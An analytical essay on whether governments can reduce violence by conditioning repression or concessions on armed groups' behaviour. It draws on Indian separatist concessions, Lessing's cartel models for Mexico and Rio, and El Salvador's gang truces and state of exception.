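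When Sambanis and colleagues rechecked the concessions, the result disappeared. Among the 51 movements in both datasets, Walter had recorded no concession in 59 percent of cases, but they found at least a minimal one in 96 percent. For example, she had recorded nothing for the Nagas, although India gave them their own state in 1963. When they put the new scores for these movements into her model, the coefficient was −0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In their own sample of 101 movements, it was slightly positive. Walter's result also depended heavily on India, which supplied almost a tenth of her cases. Without India, the coefficient halved and was no longer significant.

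Their definition of a concession is broad. It includes Morocco's 1988 agreement to a referendum on independence for Western Sahara, which never took place. But they also tried a stricter version that counted only concessions the government had implemented to a high degree. This raised the share of movements with no concession to 16 percent, and the results still did not support Walter's argument.

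The evidence better supports a narrower version of the theory. In *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, Bormann and Savun studied how other ethnic groups reacted to concessions, using data on 120 states between 1946 and 2013. New territorial rebellions were associated with autonomy that governments granted after fighting, but not with autonomy granted in peacetime. The new rebels came from groups that had neither autonomy nor a share of power in the central government.

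Bormann and Savun give India as an example. In the 1950s, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru made concessions on language only to moderates who rejected violence, and those demands led to no organised armed conflict. His daughter Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists in the late 1960s, and violent movements for autonomy spread through the Northeast. In 1989, a rebel leader from Assam's Bodo minority said that Delhi negotiated "only with those groups that show their force".

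Staniland counts more than three dozen ceasefires and peace deals in India's Northeast since 1975. He reports that the prospect of such deals has encouraged small armed groups to form so they can demand money and political concessions in exchange for disbanding. This is the risk Walter identified, but it has not stopped India from making the deals.

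## Can a state buy restraint from cartels by punishing only violence?

India's deals in the Northeast rewarded groups for having fought, which gave others a reason to start. A government can instead go easy on a group for as long as it stays peaceful. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing calls this conditional repression in *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War* (2012). He argues that whether a crackdown on drug cartels is conditional largely explains whether it ends the violence or makes it worse. By "cartel" he means any trafficking organisation strong enough to keep fighting the state, including the prison-based gangs that control many of Rio de Janeiro's favelas (poor informal settlements).

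### What a cartel fights for

Rebels attack soldiers partly because they may win. Lessing cites Fearon and Laitin's finding that rebels won outright in 24 percent of civil wars over control of the central government and 17 percent of those over autonomy. A cartel has no such prospect and would gain little from victory, since running a government would mostly bring it foreign enemies. The state cannot expect to win outright either, because competitors take over the customers of any cartel it destroys. The only possible case Lessing finds of a state ending its drug trade by force is Afghanistan, where the Taliban nearly eliminated opium production in 2001, the year they fell from power.

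Lessing therefore calls fights between cartels and states wars of constraint rather than wars of conquest, because each side aims to change the other's behaviour. A cartel wants the state to enforce the law less, and the state wants the cartel to traffic less or kill fewer people. The fighting can stop without either side disappearing, so accommodation is easier to imagine than with an insurgent army.

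But violence against the state is risky for a cartel, and most criminal groups avoid it. They pay bribes, stay anonymous and move their goods when the police come. Lessing calls this "hiding" and asks what a cartel could gain from fighting that would outweigh the extra attention.

### Violent lobbying and violent corruption

A cartel can use violence against the state to change the law or to reduce the bribes it pays. In violent lobbying, it attacks politicians or the public until the country's leaders give way, as Pablo Escobar did in his campaign against extradition from Colombia. In violent corruption, it threatens the police, soldiers and judges who enforce the law so that they accept smaller bribes. Colombians call such an offer "plata o plomo", silver or lead.

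Rivalry between cartels makes lobbying rarer. If a bombing campaign ends extradition, every trafficker in the country benefits, including those who took no part. Each cartel would therefore rather leave the bombing to someone else, especially if its enemies would benefit too. But a bribe protects only the cartel that pays it, so violent corruption remains worthwhile during a turf war.

Lobbying also requires a policy that leaders might change. In Colombia, extradition remained unsettled for a decade, and the traffickers had united against guerrilla extortion before they began lobbying. Rio's dominant syndicate occasionally used terror to influence prison policy, which was not a prominent political issue, but its attacks failed to stop a highly visible policing programme. Mexico met neither condition, because the cartels were at war with each other and President Felipe Calderón had staked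 his reputation on defeating them.

Lessing worked with organisations in the three countries to code press reports of cartel violence. In Mexico and Brazil, there were roughly a third as many reports of bombings, arson and other terror tactics as of violence against law enforcers, while in Colombia the two were about equal. This fits the argument about rivalry, although a comparison of three countries cannot rule out other explanations. The counts probably understate violent corruption, since a bomb attracts more reporters than a threat to a policeman, and a threat that works leaves no violent event to report.

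### How a crackdown raises the price of a bribe

Lessing (2016), in *Bribes and Bullets*, models a negotiation between a cartel and a police officer. The cartel knows how much it has earned, but the officer knows only the possible range. She demands a bribe. If the cartel pays, she leaves it alone. If it refuses, she enforces the law and the cartel loses a share *s* of its earnings, so it pays only when the bribe costs less than the seizure would. A higher demand brings her more money when the cartel pays but makes a refusal more likely. If every level of earnings in the range is equally likely, and fighting does not save any of the drugs, her best demand is

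(*sm* + *k* − *v*)/2

Here *m* is the most the cartel could have earned, and *k* is the harm to the officer of taking a bribe, such as guilt or the risk of prosecution. The variable *v* is the harm she expects if she enforces the law and the cartel retaliates. It is zero for a cartel that only hides.

In an invented example, the cartel earns between 0 and 100, *k* is 4, and *v* is 8 for a cartel that fights. A crackdown then doubles the share of the cartel's earnings that the police can seize.

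| Share seized | Bribe demanded if the cartel hides | Chance it refuses | Bribe demanded if the cartel fights | Chance it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 60% | 8 | 40% |
| 40% | 22 | 55% | 18 | 45% |

The threat of violence saves the cartel 4 on each bribe. The crackdown raises the officer's demand by 10 in both cases, because the cartel now has more to lose if she enforces the law. The crackdown makes a hiding cartel slightly more likely to pay, but it makes a fighting cartel more likely to refuse, and each refusal now means a shootout. This happens whenever *v* is greater than *k*, that is, when the officer fears the cartel more than she fears punishment for corruption. A crackdown by a thoroughly corrupt police force can therefore produce more fighting.

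Bribes can take most of what a trafficker earns. Lessing cites the boss of Rio's largest favela, who reported regularly paying half his revenue, and a trafficker in the Mexican state of Veracruz, who testified to paying $2.5 million a month, or about three-quarters of his. A manager in a Rio cartel told Lessing that if the cartel paid the police everything they asked for, it would end up working for them.

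Both of Fearon's obstacles to a bargain appear here. Some negotiations fail because the officer does not know how large a bribe the cartel can afford. The cartel also arms itself because the officer cannot credibly promise to keep her demands modest once the cartel is defenceless.

### The gap between two punishments

Fighting also brings extra punishment, and the state can decide how much. A cartel will fight when it gains more from fighting than it loses to the extra punishment. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that fighting is worth 3 to a cartel because it makes bribes cheaper and protects some of the drugs. If the cartel loses 10 to state repression when it hides and 14 when it fights, fighting brings 4 in extra punishment and only 3 in gains, so the cartel hides.

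Now suppose a crackdown raises the punishment to 30 for hiding and 32 for fighting. The cartel is far worse off, but violence adds only 2 to its punishment, so it fights. The state could restore the peace by raising the punishment for fighting to 34 or lowering the punishment for hiding to 28. Either change would bring the difference back to 4. The larger this difference is, the more conditional the repression, however severe it is overall.

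The example keeps the gain from violence at 3, but a crackdown can increase that too. In a simulation by Lessing, greater repression more than triples the average amount a hiding cartel pays in bribes, from 0.94 to 3.08, and buying weapons becomes worthwhile. His model also implies that sufficiently heavy repression would make every cartel hide, even if it fell equally on all of them, because the firepower needed to resist would cost too much. A state might not be able to afford that much force or use it lawfully.

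Under conditional repression, a cartel that stays peaceful keeps more of its profits, and police officers who live partly on bribes lose income. In the model, no policy minimises violence, bribery and trafficking profits all at once. The state must also be willing to forgive, because a cartel that has killed police officers has no reason to stop if it will face the full force of the state whatever it does next. This is a commitment problem for the government, which has to persuade cartels it has been pursuing that it will ease off if they stop using violence.

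Under conditional repression, a state punishes cartels more harshly when they use violence. This gives the state the same kind of leverage that an armed group has when it does far more harm if attacked than if left alone.

### Mexico's rules and how they broke down

Mexico had something close to this under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which governed for most of the twentieth century. Officials let traffickers operate if they paid and kept violence low, or at least out of sight. In 2009 the political scientists Richard Snyder and Angélica Durán-Martínez called such arrangements "state-sponsored protection rackets". If a state rewards the appearance of peace, traffickers may hide their murders better instead of committing fewer.

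The racket could be orderly. Lessing cites American grand jury testimony about a marijuana plantation where workers weighed the crop at a warehouse in front of the police agencies that would share the proceeds. Federal police got $12 a pound and the state's rural police $17. The weighing let everyone see how much the traffickers had to sell, which dealt with the officer's main difficulty in the bribe model. A political police force, the Federal Security Directorate, oversaw the trade and punished traffickers who broke the rules. When federal police arrested Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, the country's leading trafficker, in 1989, allegedly while he was negotiating a bribe with his police protector, he neither resisted nor retaliated.

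The system depended on a single party controlling every level of government. The directorate closed in 1985 after corruption scandals. The PRI then began losing local and state elections, and later lost Congress and, in 2000, the presidency. Different parties now ran different police forces, so no official could promise a trafficker protection or threaten him with punishment everywhere. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) discusses research by Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley, who found that state officials had also enforced agreements between cartels. When a different party won the governorship, this enforcement broke down and cartels built private militias to guard their routes.

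Lessing thinks Snyder and Durán-Martínez explain well why the racket collapsed, but not why violence followed. Traffickers could have gone on quietly bribing whichever officials were in charge. He argues they began to fight because the fragmented state could no longer punish violence enough to deter them.

Calderón then deliberately made repression less conditional. In December 2006, less than two weeks after taking office, he sent the army against the cartels and promised to pursue them without distinction. Lessing reports that killings between cartels and the state rose tenfold during Calderón's six-year term. Three years earlier, *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (Lessing 2013) had put the increase at ninefold. Attacks on soldiers, which had been almost unheard of, reached about 600 in 2011.

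These figures should be kept separate from Mexico's much larger total of drug-related killings, which Lessing puts at about 70,000 over the term. About 88 percent of drug-related homicides were among traffickers. The two kinds of violence did not rise and fall in the same places at the same times, so an explanation of one may not explain the other.

There is fairly strong evidence that Mexico's repression became less conditional, but weaker evidence, as Lessing acknowledges, that cartels fought specifically to lower bribes. His best support for the bribery claim is that attacks on the state were only very weakly correlated with drug seizures. If cartels had been fighting mainly to protect their shipments, there should have been more attacks where the government seized more drugs. But the crackdown also killed leaders and split organisations, and either could have led to attacks on soldiers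 without any change in the price of bribes. Fragmentation also made selective punishment harder, because a state chasing many small cartels has less force to spare for the most violent one.

### Rio's announced invasions

Rio's police had long given traffickers little reason to hold their fire. In a study by Ignacio Cano that Lessing uses, police in favelas killed more than eight non-white people for every one they wounded. The ratio was about two for white people outside favelas, and it is below one in American cities. A trafficker who dropped his gun could not count on surviving. Among 230 traffickers in another study, 68 percent had been in an armed confrontation with police and 54 percent had suffered police extortion, but only 53 percent had ever been arrested.

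In a small experiment in 2001, police stationed in a handful of favelas left traffickers alone if they did not carry guns openly, sell drugs near schools or employ children. Homicides there fell to zero in the first year. In 2003 a hard-liner replaced the programme's commander, police violence rose, and the traffickers went back to fighting.

Governor Sérgio Cabral began with an ordinary crackdown. In 2007, police killed a record 1,330 civilians in armed confrontations but failed to take Alemão, a large group of favelas that was the main cartel's stronghold. In 2008, his government introduced a strategy called pacification. It announced each occupation of a favela in advance, so that traffickers could flee or hide their guns and blend in with residents. It then installed a permanent Police Pacification Unit, which put reducing violence ahead of arresting drug dealers.

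The biggest test came in November 2010, when 2,700 police and soldiers surrounded Alemão. About 1,000 traffickers had gathered there, many of them from favelas the state had already occupied, and even police commanders expected a bloodbath. The operation took a few hours, and three people died. A year later the state took Rocinha, the city's largest favela, without firing a shot. According to Lessing, police killings in armed confrontations averaged about 1,000 a year from 2002 to 2008 and fell to 525 in 2011. In a later paper, he reports that cartel-state violence fell 68 percent, to its lowest level in a decade.

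Killings by police would fall if officers shot fewer people, even if traffickers behaved the same. The capture of Alemão is better evidence that traffickers changed their behaviour, since they had the men and weapons to resist and mostly left. But the state brought overwhelming force there while also offering an easier way out. In Lessing's own model, enough force makes cartels hide even without conditions, so the case cannot show how much of the effect came from conditionality. The 2001 experiment better separates the effect of conditionality from that of force, but it covered only a few favelas.

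Lessing considers another explanation, that the new police units won residents' trust and so deprived traffickers of support. He rejects it because the change came too quickly, often while shock troops still occupied the favelas and before the new units arrived.

But from 2013, traffickers in some of the larger pacified favelas went back to fighting, again quite suddenly. Lessing told InSight Crime, an outlet that covers organised crime in Latin America, that early success had led to demand for more units than the state could provide without abandoning the programme's principles. As resources ran short, violence returned and cases of excessive force by police undermined public support. On his account, peaceful traffickers could no longer rely on better treatment, but a loss of police strength alone would have led to much the same return to violence.

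### When the cartels are fighting each other

Most of the people killed in Mexico's drug war died in fighting between traffickers, which Lessing's model leaves out because it has only one cartel. Castillo and Kronick model this fighting. In their model, cartels compete for smuggling routes and can keep the peace only if each expects to lose more from a future war than it would gain by attacking now.

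In an invented example of their model, three equal cartels share a market worth 90 a year. Each earns 30 under a truce. A cartel that breaks the truce takes nearly the whole 90 for one year, but permanent turf war follows, and the cost of fighting leaves each cartel only 10 a year. The truce holds if each cartel values income next year at least 0.75 times as much as the same income this year. With six cartels, the threshold rises to about 0.86.

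How much weight a cartel boss gives to next year's income depends partly on whether he expects to still be in charge. If he would value a guaranteed payment next year at 0.95 of its worth today, and has a 90 percent chance of keeping his post, the overall weight is about 0.86, and three cartels can keep their truce. If arrests and killings reduce that chance to 75 percent, the weight falls to about 0.71 and the truce fails. This would explain how hunting cartel leaders could cause fighting even among cartels whose leaders are still free.

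Drug seizures can also increase violence. They reduce supply and raise the price, and if drug users do not cut back much, traffickers' total profits rise. Castillo and Kronick estimate that this happens as long as a 1 percent price increase reduces consumption by less than about 1.1 percent, and many estimates for cocaine fall in that range. Higher profits give cartels that are already fighting a reason to fight harder over routes, though they do not necessarily end a peace between patient cartels.

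A government might therefore threaten to increase seizures against every cartel if violence passes a certain level. Under the same conditions, this would reward the cartel that broke the truce, because it would have captured extra routes just as the increased seizures made them more profitable. Threatening to arrest more leaders from every cartel makes breaking the truce less attractive, but it can also make the other cartels too impatient to punish the one that broke it.

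The result is different if the state increases seizures only against the cartel that attacked first. That cartel's routes lose value, but its rivals' routes do not. In a market with six cartels, this could backfire only if a 1 percent price rise cut consumption by less than about a sixth of 1 percent, which is a weaker response than the most pessimistic estimates for cocaine. Arresting only the offending cartel's leaders reduces violence in every version of the model.

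This criticism applies to a crude form of conditional repression, and Lessing already ties punishment to what each cartel does. But it shows that a promise to "get tough when violence rises" can be worse than no promise if the state applies it to all cartels. Castillo and Kronick did not model attacks on the police, so their results don't show how to prevent them. They also assume a fixed number of equally efficient cartels and a government that knows which of them broke the truce.

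Castillo and Kronick's model suggests another explanation for Mexico's violence after 2006. Around 2008, the Colombian and American governments moved from destroying coca crops to seizing cocaine, which was more effective. An earlier study they cite estimated that each 1 percent fall in the cocaine supply raised homicide rates by 0.12 to 0.16 percent in the Mexican municipalities most exposed to trafficking. Before 2006, seizures had no such effect. Calderón's campaign against cartel leaders may have ended the peace that had held through earlier seizures.

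### Who did it, who enforces it and who takes the blame

To punish only the cartel responsible for an attack, the government has to know which one it was. Lessing lists false-flag attacks among the tactics of cartels at war with each other. Selective punishment makes such attacks more attractive, because a cartel that can frame its rival gets the state to fight that rival. There is usually an obvious suspect after a gun battle in a Rio favela that one gang controls, but there may not be when a body is found beside a Mexican highway. The rule also has to be simple enough for traffickers to know when they are breaking it. Lessing told InSight Crime that it needs a "bright line". The 2001 experiment's ban on openly carrying guns was one, much like the Naga ceasefire's rule against displaying weapons.

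The police who would enforce the rule may profit from breaking it. An officer told to ignore unarmed dealers loses the threat that makes them pay bribes, but she can restore it by raiding them anyway. If enough officers do this, traffickers no longer get better treatment by hiding instead of fighting, and the policy fails. Reducing police corruption first does not necessarily solve the problem. In Lessing's model, a more honest force that pursues every trafficker equally makes hiding less worthwhile and can push a quiet cartel into using threats.

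Voters may object even if the police cooperate. When journalists showed José Beltrame, Rio's public security secretary, footage of drug sales in a pacified favela, he replied that nobody in it appeared to be armed, and that this was worth far more than stopping the sale of a few packets of cocaine. Few politicians want to defend a policy in those terms, and gang truces have met similar hostility. Lessing suggests that leaders with a reputation for toughness can defend leniency more easily, especially if they describe it as an operational necessity. Colombia found a less conspicuous method after Escobar's death. The authorities went after whichever traffickers had become most prominent and troublesome, an approach that a former American drug enforcement official described to Lessing as "mowing the lawn". But prominence is a poor test if the aim is to reduce violence, because a trafficker can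 become prominent just by growing rich.

Both countries have recently leaned towards force. Mexico's government under President Claudia Sheinbaum sent 29 imprisoned cartel figures to the United States in February 2025 and another 26 that August. They came from several rival organisations and seem to have been chosen more for the American criminal charges against them than for any recent violence against the Mexican state. In October 2025 Rio's police raided the Comando Vermelho, the city's dominant syndicate, in Alemão and neighbouring Penha. More than 120 people died, including four police officers.

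## What did truces with gangs in Central America achieve, and why did they end?

El Salvador has gone further than Mexico or Brazil in both leniency and force. In 2012 its government helped rival street gangs make a truce. In 2022 a different government began jailing anyone it suspected of gang membership, and by November 2026 it had made more than 93,000 arrests in a country of about six million people.

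The gangs are Mara Salvatrucha, usually called MS-13, and Barrio 18, which has split into two factions. Both came from Los Angeles and grew in El Salvador after the United States began deporting immigrants with criminal records in the 1990s. People close to them estimated in 2013 that the gangs had 60,000 members at large and 10,000 in prison. Most of their income comes from extorting shops, bus drivers and delivery firms in the neighbourhoods they control, so they fight each other for territory.

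In the early 2000s, governments responded with mass arrests, a policy known as *mano dura* (iron fist). The political scientist José Miguel Cruz told the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) that this made extortion worse. Imprisoned gang members demanded money from those outside, who extorted more from residents to supply it, and prisoners also extorted people directly by mobile phone. The arrests also put many gang leaders in prison, which mattered later because officials could isolate them there or let them talk.

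### The truce of 2012

David Munguía Payés, a retired general, became El Salvador's security minister in November 2011 and promised to cut homicides by at least 30 percent. Most Salvadorans expected even harsher policing. Instead, with President Mauricio Funes's backing, he let two outsiders into the high-security prison at Zacatecoluca to talk to the gangs' senior leaders. They were Raúl Mijango, a former guerrilla commander and member of parliament, and Fabio Colindres, the Catholic bishop to the armed forces. *The Politics of Violence Reduction* (van der Borgh and Savenije, 2019) bases its account of what Munguía Payés did on interviews with officials, mediators and gang leaders.

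In March 2012 the gang leaders promised to reduce killings and stop attacking police and soldiers. The government agreed to take the army out of the prisons, improve conditions there and move about thirty of the leaders to ordinary prisons. The transfers rewarded the leaders and also let them enforce the truce, because they could now pass orders to members outside. Mijango recalled that a gang needed about 90 people to consent to an internal agreement. The two sides wrote nothing down about what would happen if members on the streets disobeyed, and left that to the leaders. Rumours that the government also paid the leaders have persisted without proof.

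Homicides fell at once from almost 14 a day to five. For 2012 as a whole, the rate dropped 41 percent to 41.2 per 100,000 people, which implies about 70 the year before.

The news site El Faro revealed the deal within days. The government denied it until September, when Munguía Payés said he and the president were fully responsible. By then the Organization of American States (OAS) was supporting the truce, and the European Union later promised money. The United States opposed the truce. In October 2012 the US Treasury designated MS-13 a transnational criminal organisation, and the American aid agency barred spending its funds on anything connected with the truce.

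Most Salvadorans had never liked the deal, and party leaders supported it only while it seemed to work. The leaders withdrew their support between April and June 2013, as the 2014 presidential election approached. The chief prosecutor called the truce a "false and hypocritical negotiation" on television. On 12 May the country's bishops condemned the gangs' continuing threats and violence as terrorism. The next day the candidate of ARENA, the main right-wing party, denounced the truce. The other candidates soon did the same, including the left's Salvador Sánchez Cerén, who had endorsed it on 2 May.

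The truce collapsed mainly because of a court ruling on a different matter. On 17 May the Constitutional Court ruled that a general could not run public security, so Munguía Payés lost his post. His successor stopped the meetings between rival gang leaders and cut off their contact with the mediators, so the leaders could no longer settle disputes between the gangs or easily control their members. Mijango later said that the truce ended that June, although other accounts say it lasted a few more months. Prosecutors arrested several of the gangs' representatives in May 2014. Sánchez Cerén became president the next month and returned to open confrontation with the gangs.

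The killing that followed was far worse than before the truce. In May 2015 alone the authorities recorded 635 killings, according to The Nation's *El Salvador’s Gang Violence*, which also describes suspicions that security forces were executing gang members. News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026) gives the official homicide rate for that year as 106.3, while researchers often use 103. iDNES.cz's *„Už nikdy nespatří světlo světa.“ Salvador schválil doživotí pro mladistvé* gives rates of 36 in 2019 and about 1 in 2025.

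| Year | Homicides per 100,000 people | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about 70 | Before the truce |
| 2012 | 41.2 | Truce from March |
| 2015 | 103 to 106 | Open confrontation |
| 2019 | 36 | A later pact between the gangs; Nayib Bukele becomes president |
| 2025 | about 1 | Mass imprisonment |

Prosecutors later charged men who had helped arrange the truce. They accused Mijango of conspiring with gang members to extort a food company, a charge he called political. When Harper's (2019) interviewed him in prison, he was sharing a cell designed for four with sixteen other men. In 2023 a court sentenced Funes, in his absence, to 14 years over the truce and Munguía Payés to 18. These cases gave later officials good reason to keep any dealings with the gangs secret.

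### Fewer murders or fewer bodies?

The truce was a loose form of conditional repression. It rewarded gang leaders when the number of recorded murders fell, whether their members were killing fewer people or hiding more of the bodies.

*Hiding violence to deal with the state* (Cruz and Durán-Martínez, 2016) compares the Salvadoran truce with criminal pacts in Medellín, Colombia. Most observers had thought the Salvadoran gangs too loosely organised to coordinate their violence, and earlier attempts at agreements had achieved much less. Cruz and Durán-Martínez argue that pacts can reduce homicides under two conditions: the state must take part directly, so that it can give and withdraw rewards, and the criminal organisations must be cohesive enough for their leaders to control territory and keep their word.

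If a gang is organised enough for its leaders to stop a killing, they can also order members to carry it out less conspicuously. Cruz and Durán-Martínez therefore stress how visible violence is, as well as how much of it there is. Van der Borgh and Savenije read them as claiming that the truce merely made violence less visible.

*Looking hard at disappearances in El Salvador* (El Salvador Perspectives, 2021) describes research by the Salvadoran legal foundation FESPAD, which found that reports of disappearances rose abruptly during the truce. The attorney general's office found 158 hidden graves between 2014 and 2016, compared with 80 in the previous eight years. The murder statistics for this period clearly left out some victims.

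Hidden killings are unlikely to account for the whole fall. Nine fewer murders a day is nearly 3,300 a year. To offset one year's fall, the 158 graves would have needed to hold about 20 bodies each, and some probably date from before or after the truce. Investigators will have missed many graves, but they may also have found more because they were looking harder. Most likely, the gangs killed far fewer people and hid a larger share of the bodies.

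Honduras offers a rough test of the two conditions. In May 2013, as the Salvadoran truce was losing political support, imprisoned leaders of MS-13 and Barrio 18 in San Pedro Sula announced a similar truce. A Catholic bishop, Rómulo Emiliani, mediated with help from the OAS, and President Porfirio Lobo welcomed the initiative. But his government offered the leaders nothing comparable to the Salvadoran prison transfers, and the gangs made their promises separately rather than agreeing terms with each other. Homicides did not fall nearly as sharply as they had in El Salvador. Honduran gangs were also less centralised, and drug traffickers were responsible for much of the country's violence. The failure is consistent with Cruz and Durán-Martínez's argument, but both conditions were weak in Honduras, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

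### What peace between gangs cost everyone else

The Salvadoran deal covered killings, but extortion continued. When gangs stop fighting, they may demand less because they need less money for weapons, or they may collect more because they have more time. Brown, Montero and colleagues (2024), in *Market Structure and Extortion*, tested these possibilities with the records of a large distributor of consumer goods and medicines.

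The firm's drivers stopped before entering a gang's territory, met its representative and phoned the firm's security team, which agreed on the amount and logged it. Between March 2012 and March 2019, the team recorded 51,576 payments of 50 cents to $140. The firm typically paid about $16 a day for each truck the gangs charged, roughly half the daily cost of its driver. The gangs rarely looked inside the trucks and seem to have based their demands on the kind of shop receiving the delivery and charged more in richer places.

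The records begin in the month of the 2012 truce, so they cannot be used to measure its effect on extortion. Brown and colleagues studied a later agreement. On 26 March 2016 the gangs announced that they would respect each other's territory and set up a 12-member committee to settle disputes. Religious leaders helped, but this time the government did not. The homicide rate fell by nearly half over the next three months.

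The pact should have changed little in municipalities that one gang already controlled, because that gang had no local rival to make peace with. Brown and colleagues used these municipalities as a control group for those where gangs had been competing. Payments in the contested municipalities rose by 20 to 25 percent relative to the control group, and by 35 percent in the more developed areas. There was also evidence that gangs made more threats.

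Their model explains why peace might have this effect. A gang's profit is

*seq* − *ϕhe*

Here *s* is the gang's share of the territory, *e* is the fee it charges the distributor per unit, *q* is the number of units, *h* is the violence it uses against its rival, and *ϕ* is police pressure. The cost of fighting is multiplied by the fee, so collecting an extra dollar is more expensive for a gang at war. A pact reduces *h* to zero and removes that cost.

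In an invented example, customers buy 2 − *p* units at price *p*, and *ϕ* is 1. Two gangs that fight over the territory each charge the distributor 0.83 a unit. If they make peace and split the territory equally, each charges 1.00, about 21 percent more. The distributor passes on part of the increase, raising the shop price from 1.41 to 1.50.

The real distributor also passed on its costs. Higher extortion increased wholesale costs by 12 percent for the shop nearest to where the gang collected. Prices rose most for goods that people cannot easily do without, such as staple foods. Retail medicine prices rose by 8 percent, and hospital visits for chronic illnesses that medicine might control rose by 9 percent.

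The Salvadoran government also introduced tougher measures against the gangs in 2016, but Brown and colleagues report that allowing for these did not alter their result. Their extortion data come from a single large firm with its own security team, and a market trader who faces a gang alone may have fared differently. Even so, cutting murders by nearly half is a large gain relative to the rise in extortion. The greater concern is what the gangs could do with the extra money.

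### Bukele's secret dealings

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in June 2019. Homicides continued to fall, and by 2021 the murder rate was about half its 2019 level. Bukele credited his security plan, which put more police and soldiers into gang areas. Global Initiative's *Lethal Negotiations* (2022) found signs of another cause, secret negotiations between officials and the leaders of MS-13 and both factions of Barrio 18. Under the apparent deal, the gangs would reduce street violence and provide electoral support in exchange for benefits for their imprisoned members.

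Global Americans' *The Emerging Gang State in El Salvador* describes repeated deals of this kind, in which governments wanted fewer murders and access to gang territory for the ruling party. It says that Bukele, as mayor of San Salvador, made a deal with Barrio 18 so that he could refurbish a commercial centre. It also notes that negotiating with the gangs is illegal because the law classes them as terrorists, and that Bukele's government has prosecuted former officials for doing so.

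Much of the public evidence comes from El Faro. In September 2020 it published prison logs and intelligence reports that recorded officials visiting jailed MS-13 leaders. It later published recordings of Carlos Marroquín, a government official, discussing the arrangement with a gang contact, and in 2025, filmed interviews with Barrio 18 leaders. The gang leaders have reasons to embarrass Bukele, but the logs and recordings do not rely on their testimony.

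The US government made similar allegations in December 2021, when the Treasury imposed sanctions on Marroquín and on Osiris Luna, the head of the prison system. It alleged that the two had led secret meetings with gang leaders, and that the government gave the gangs money and prison privileges in return for fewer murders and political support. In an indictment of MS-13 leaders unsealed in 2023, federal prosecutors in New York alleged that the gang had agreed to reduce the number of public murders while its leaders continued to authorise killings in which members hid the bodies. Cruz and Durán-Martínez had described a very similar practice in the 2012 truce. Neither the sanctions nor the indictment required the US government to prove its claims at trial. In 2025 it dropped its case against one of the indicted leaders and sent him back to El Salvador, which removed one chance to test such claims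 in court.

Bukele has consistently denied making any deal, and has pointed to the harsh conditions in which his government holds gang members. But the government could treat most prisoners harshly and still do favours for a few leaders, and his denials do not explain El Faro's records. It is reasonably clear that the talks took place, but less clear what each side promised. There is also no good measure of how much of the fall in murders the talks produced, because homicides had already been declining since 2016 and the gangs' own pact was still in force.

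### The killings of March 2022 and the state of exception

The gangs killed more than 80 people over a weekend in late March 2022, 62 of them on a single day. ABC Color's *Régimen de excepción en El Salvador cumple 4 años de vigencia* (2026) cites El Faro's finding that the killings followed the collapse of the gangs' pact with Bukele's government. El Faro reported that MS-13 was retaliating for the arrest of members who believed the pact protected them.

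On 27 March, at Bukele's request, the legislature declared a state of exception, an emergency regime that suspends constitutional rights. Pulso's *Congreso de El Salvador aprueba nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026) lists the main changes. Police no longer have to tell people why they are being arrested or let them see a lawyer. Police can hold people for 15 days without a hearing, up from 72 hours, and intercept communications without a warrant. The legislature also made gang membership punishable by 20 to 40 years in prison. In 2026 it introduced life sentences for murderers, rapists and terrorists, including minors.

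The state of emergency was meant to last 30 days, but the legislature has renewed it every month since. The most recent renewal, on 24 November 2026, extended it to 26 December. Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026) reports the government's case for this 57th extension. In the decree, the government cites more than 93,694 arrests and over 12,500 convictions, and says that gang remnants still communicate through encrypted messages, practise extortion and try to recruit minors. A government that wants to keep emergency powers has a reason to say that gangs remain active, though some remnants probably do exist.

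Only about 13 percent of the arrests have led to a conviction. In October the attorney general told legislators that courts had convicted 98 percent of the gang defendants who had received a verdict, according to Infobae's *Con más de 10,000 pandilleros condenados, El Salvador extiende por 56.ª vez* (2026). That figure leaves out the much larger number who have not received one.

The best evidence of wrongful arrest is Bukele's own statement that the authorities have released 8,000 innocent people, nearly 9 percent of those arrested by then. Human rights groups think many more are still in prison. By March 2026 they had counted 6,889 complaints of abuse, 98 percent of which involved arbitrary detention. Vanguardia's *A cuatro años de estado de excepción en El Salvador* describes the case of José Alfredo Vega, a 28-year-old whom police arrested in May 2022. They told his father they were acting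 on an anonymous call. Vega died of sepsis in custody in April 2025. His parents say he had no connection with the gangs and that the family had once fled its home because of them.

Amnesty International had documented 470 deaths in custody by July 2026 and accused the state of crimes against humanity (Mateos, 2026, *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción*). The legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario had counted 592 by November and said that 94 percent of the dead did not fit the profile of a gang member (Amaya, *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción*). It believes the true total could exceed 2,000. Some prisoners would have died in any population of this size, but complaints to humanitarian groups describe signs of violence in most cases (La Prensa, 2026, *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000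 arrestos*). The government has repeatedly denied the allegations of torture and deaths, including before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which has called for an end to the state of exception.

If all 592 of these deaths were killings that the murder statistics left out, they would add about 2 per 100,000 to each year's official homicide rate. The higher estimate of 2,000 deaths would add about 7. Either would make the official rate of about 1 badly misleading, but the rate would still be far below the 36 of 2019, so the fall in murders is real. About 85 percent of Salvadorans support the regime. La Prensa also reports that analysts think the government has used it to silence critics.

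### Did the truces make the gangs stronger or weaker?

Critics of the 2012 truce argued that it let the gangs grow, and good evidence supports part of this claim. The prison transfers restored the older leaders' authority over members on the streets. The 2016 pact increased extortion income, at least from one large firm. A richer and better organised gang is harder to defeat and can do more harm if the state attacks it, and both affect the calculation in the first section.

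In 2015 the murder rate was about one and a half times its level before the truce, which fits this argument. But the government had also returned to open confrontation by then, and the figures don't show how much each cause contributed. There is also no reliable count of gang members before and after the truce.

The crackdown of 2022 succeeded, however, so the truces had not made the gangs too strong to destroy. The gangs killed more than 80 people in a weekend but put up little armed resistance when soldiers and police came to arrest them. Their power over governments had depended largely on killing civilians, which embarrassed any president who had promised fewer murders but did not help the gangs much against an army making arrests house by house.

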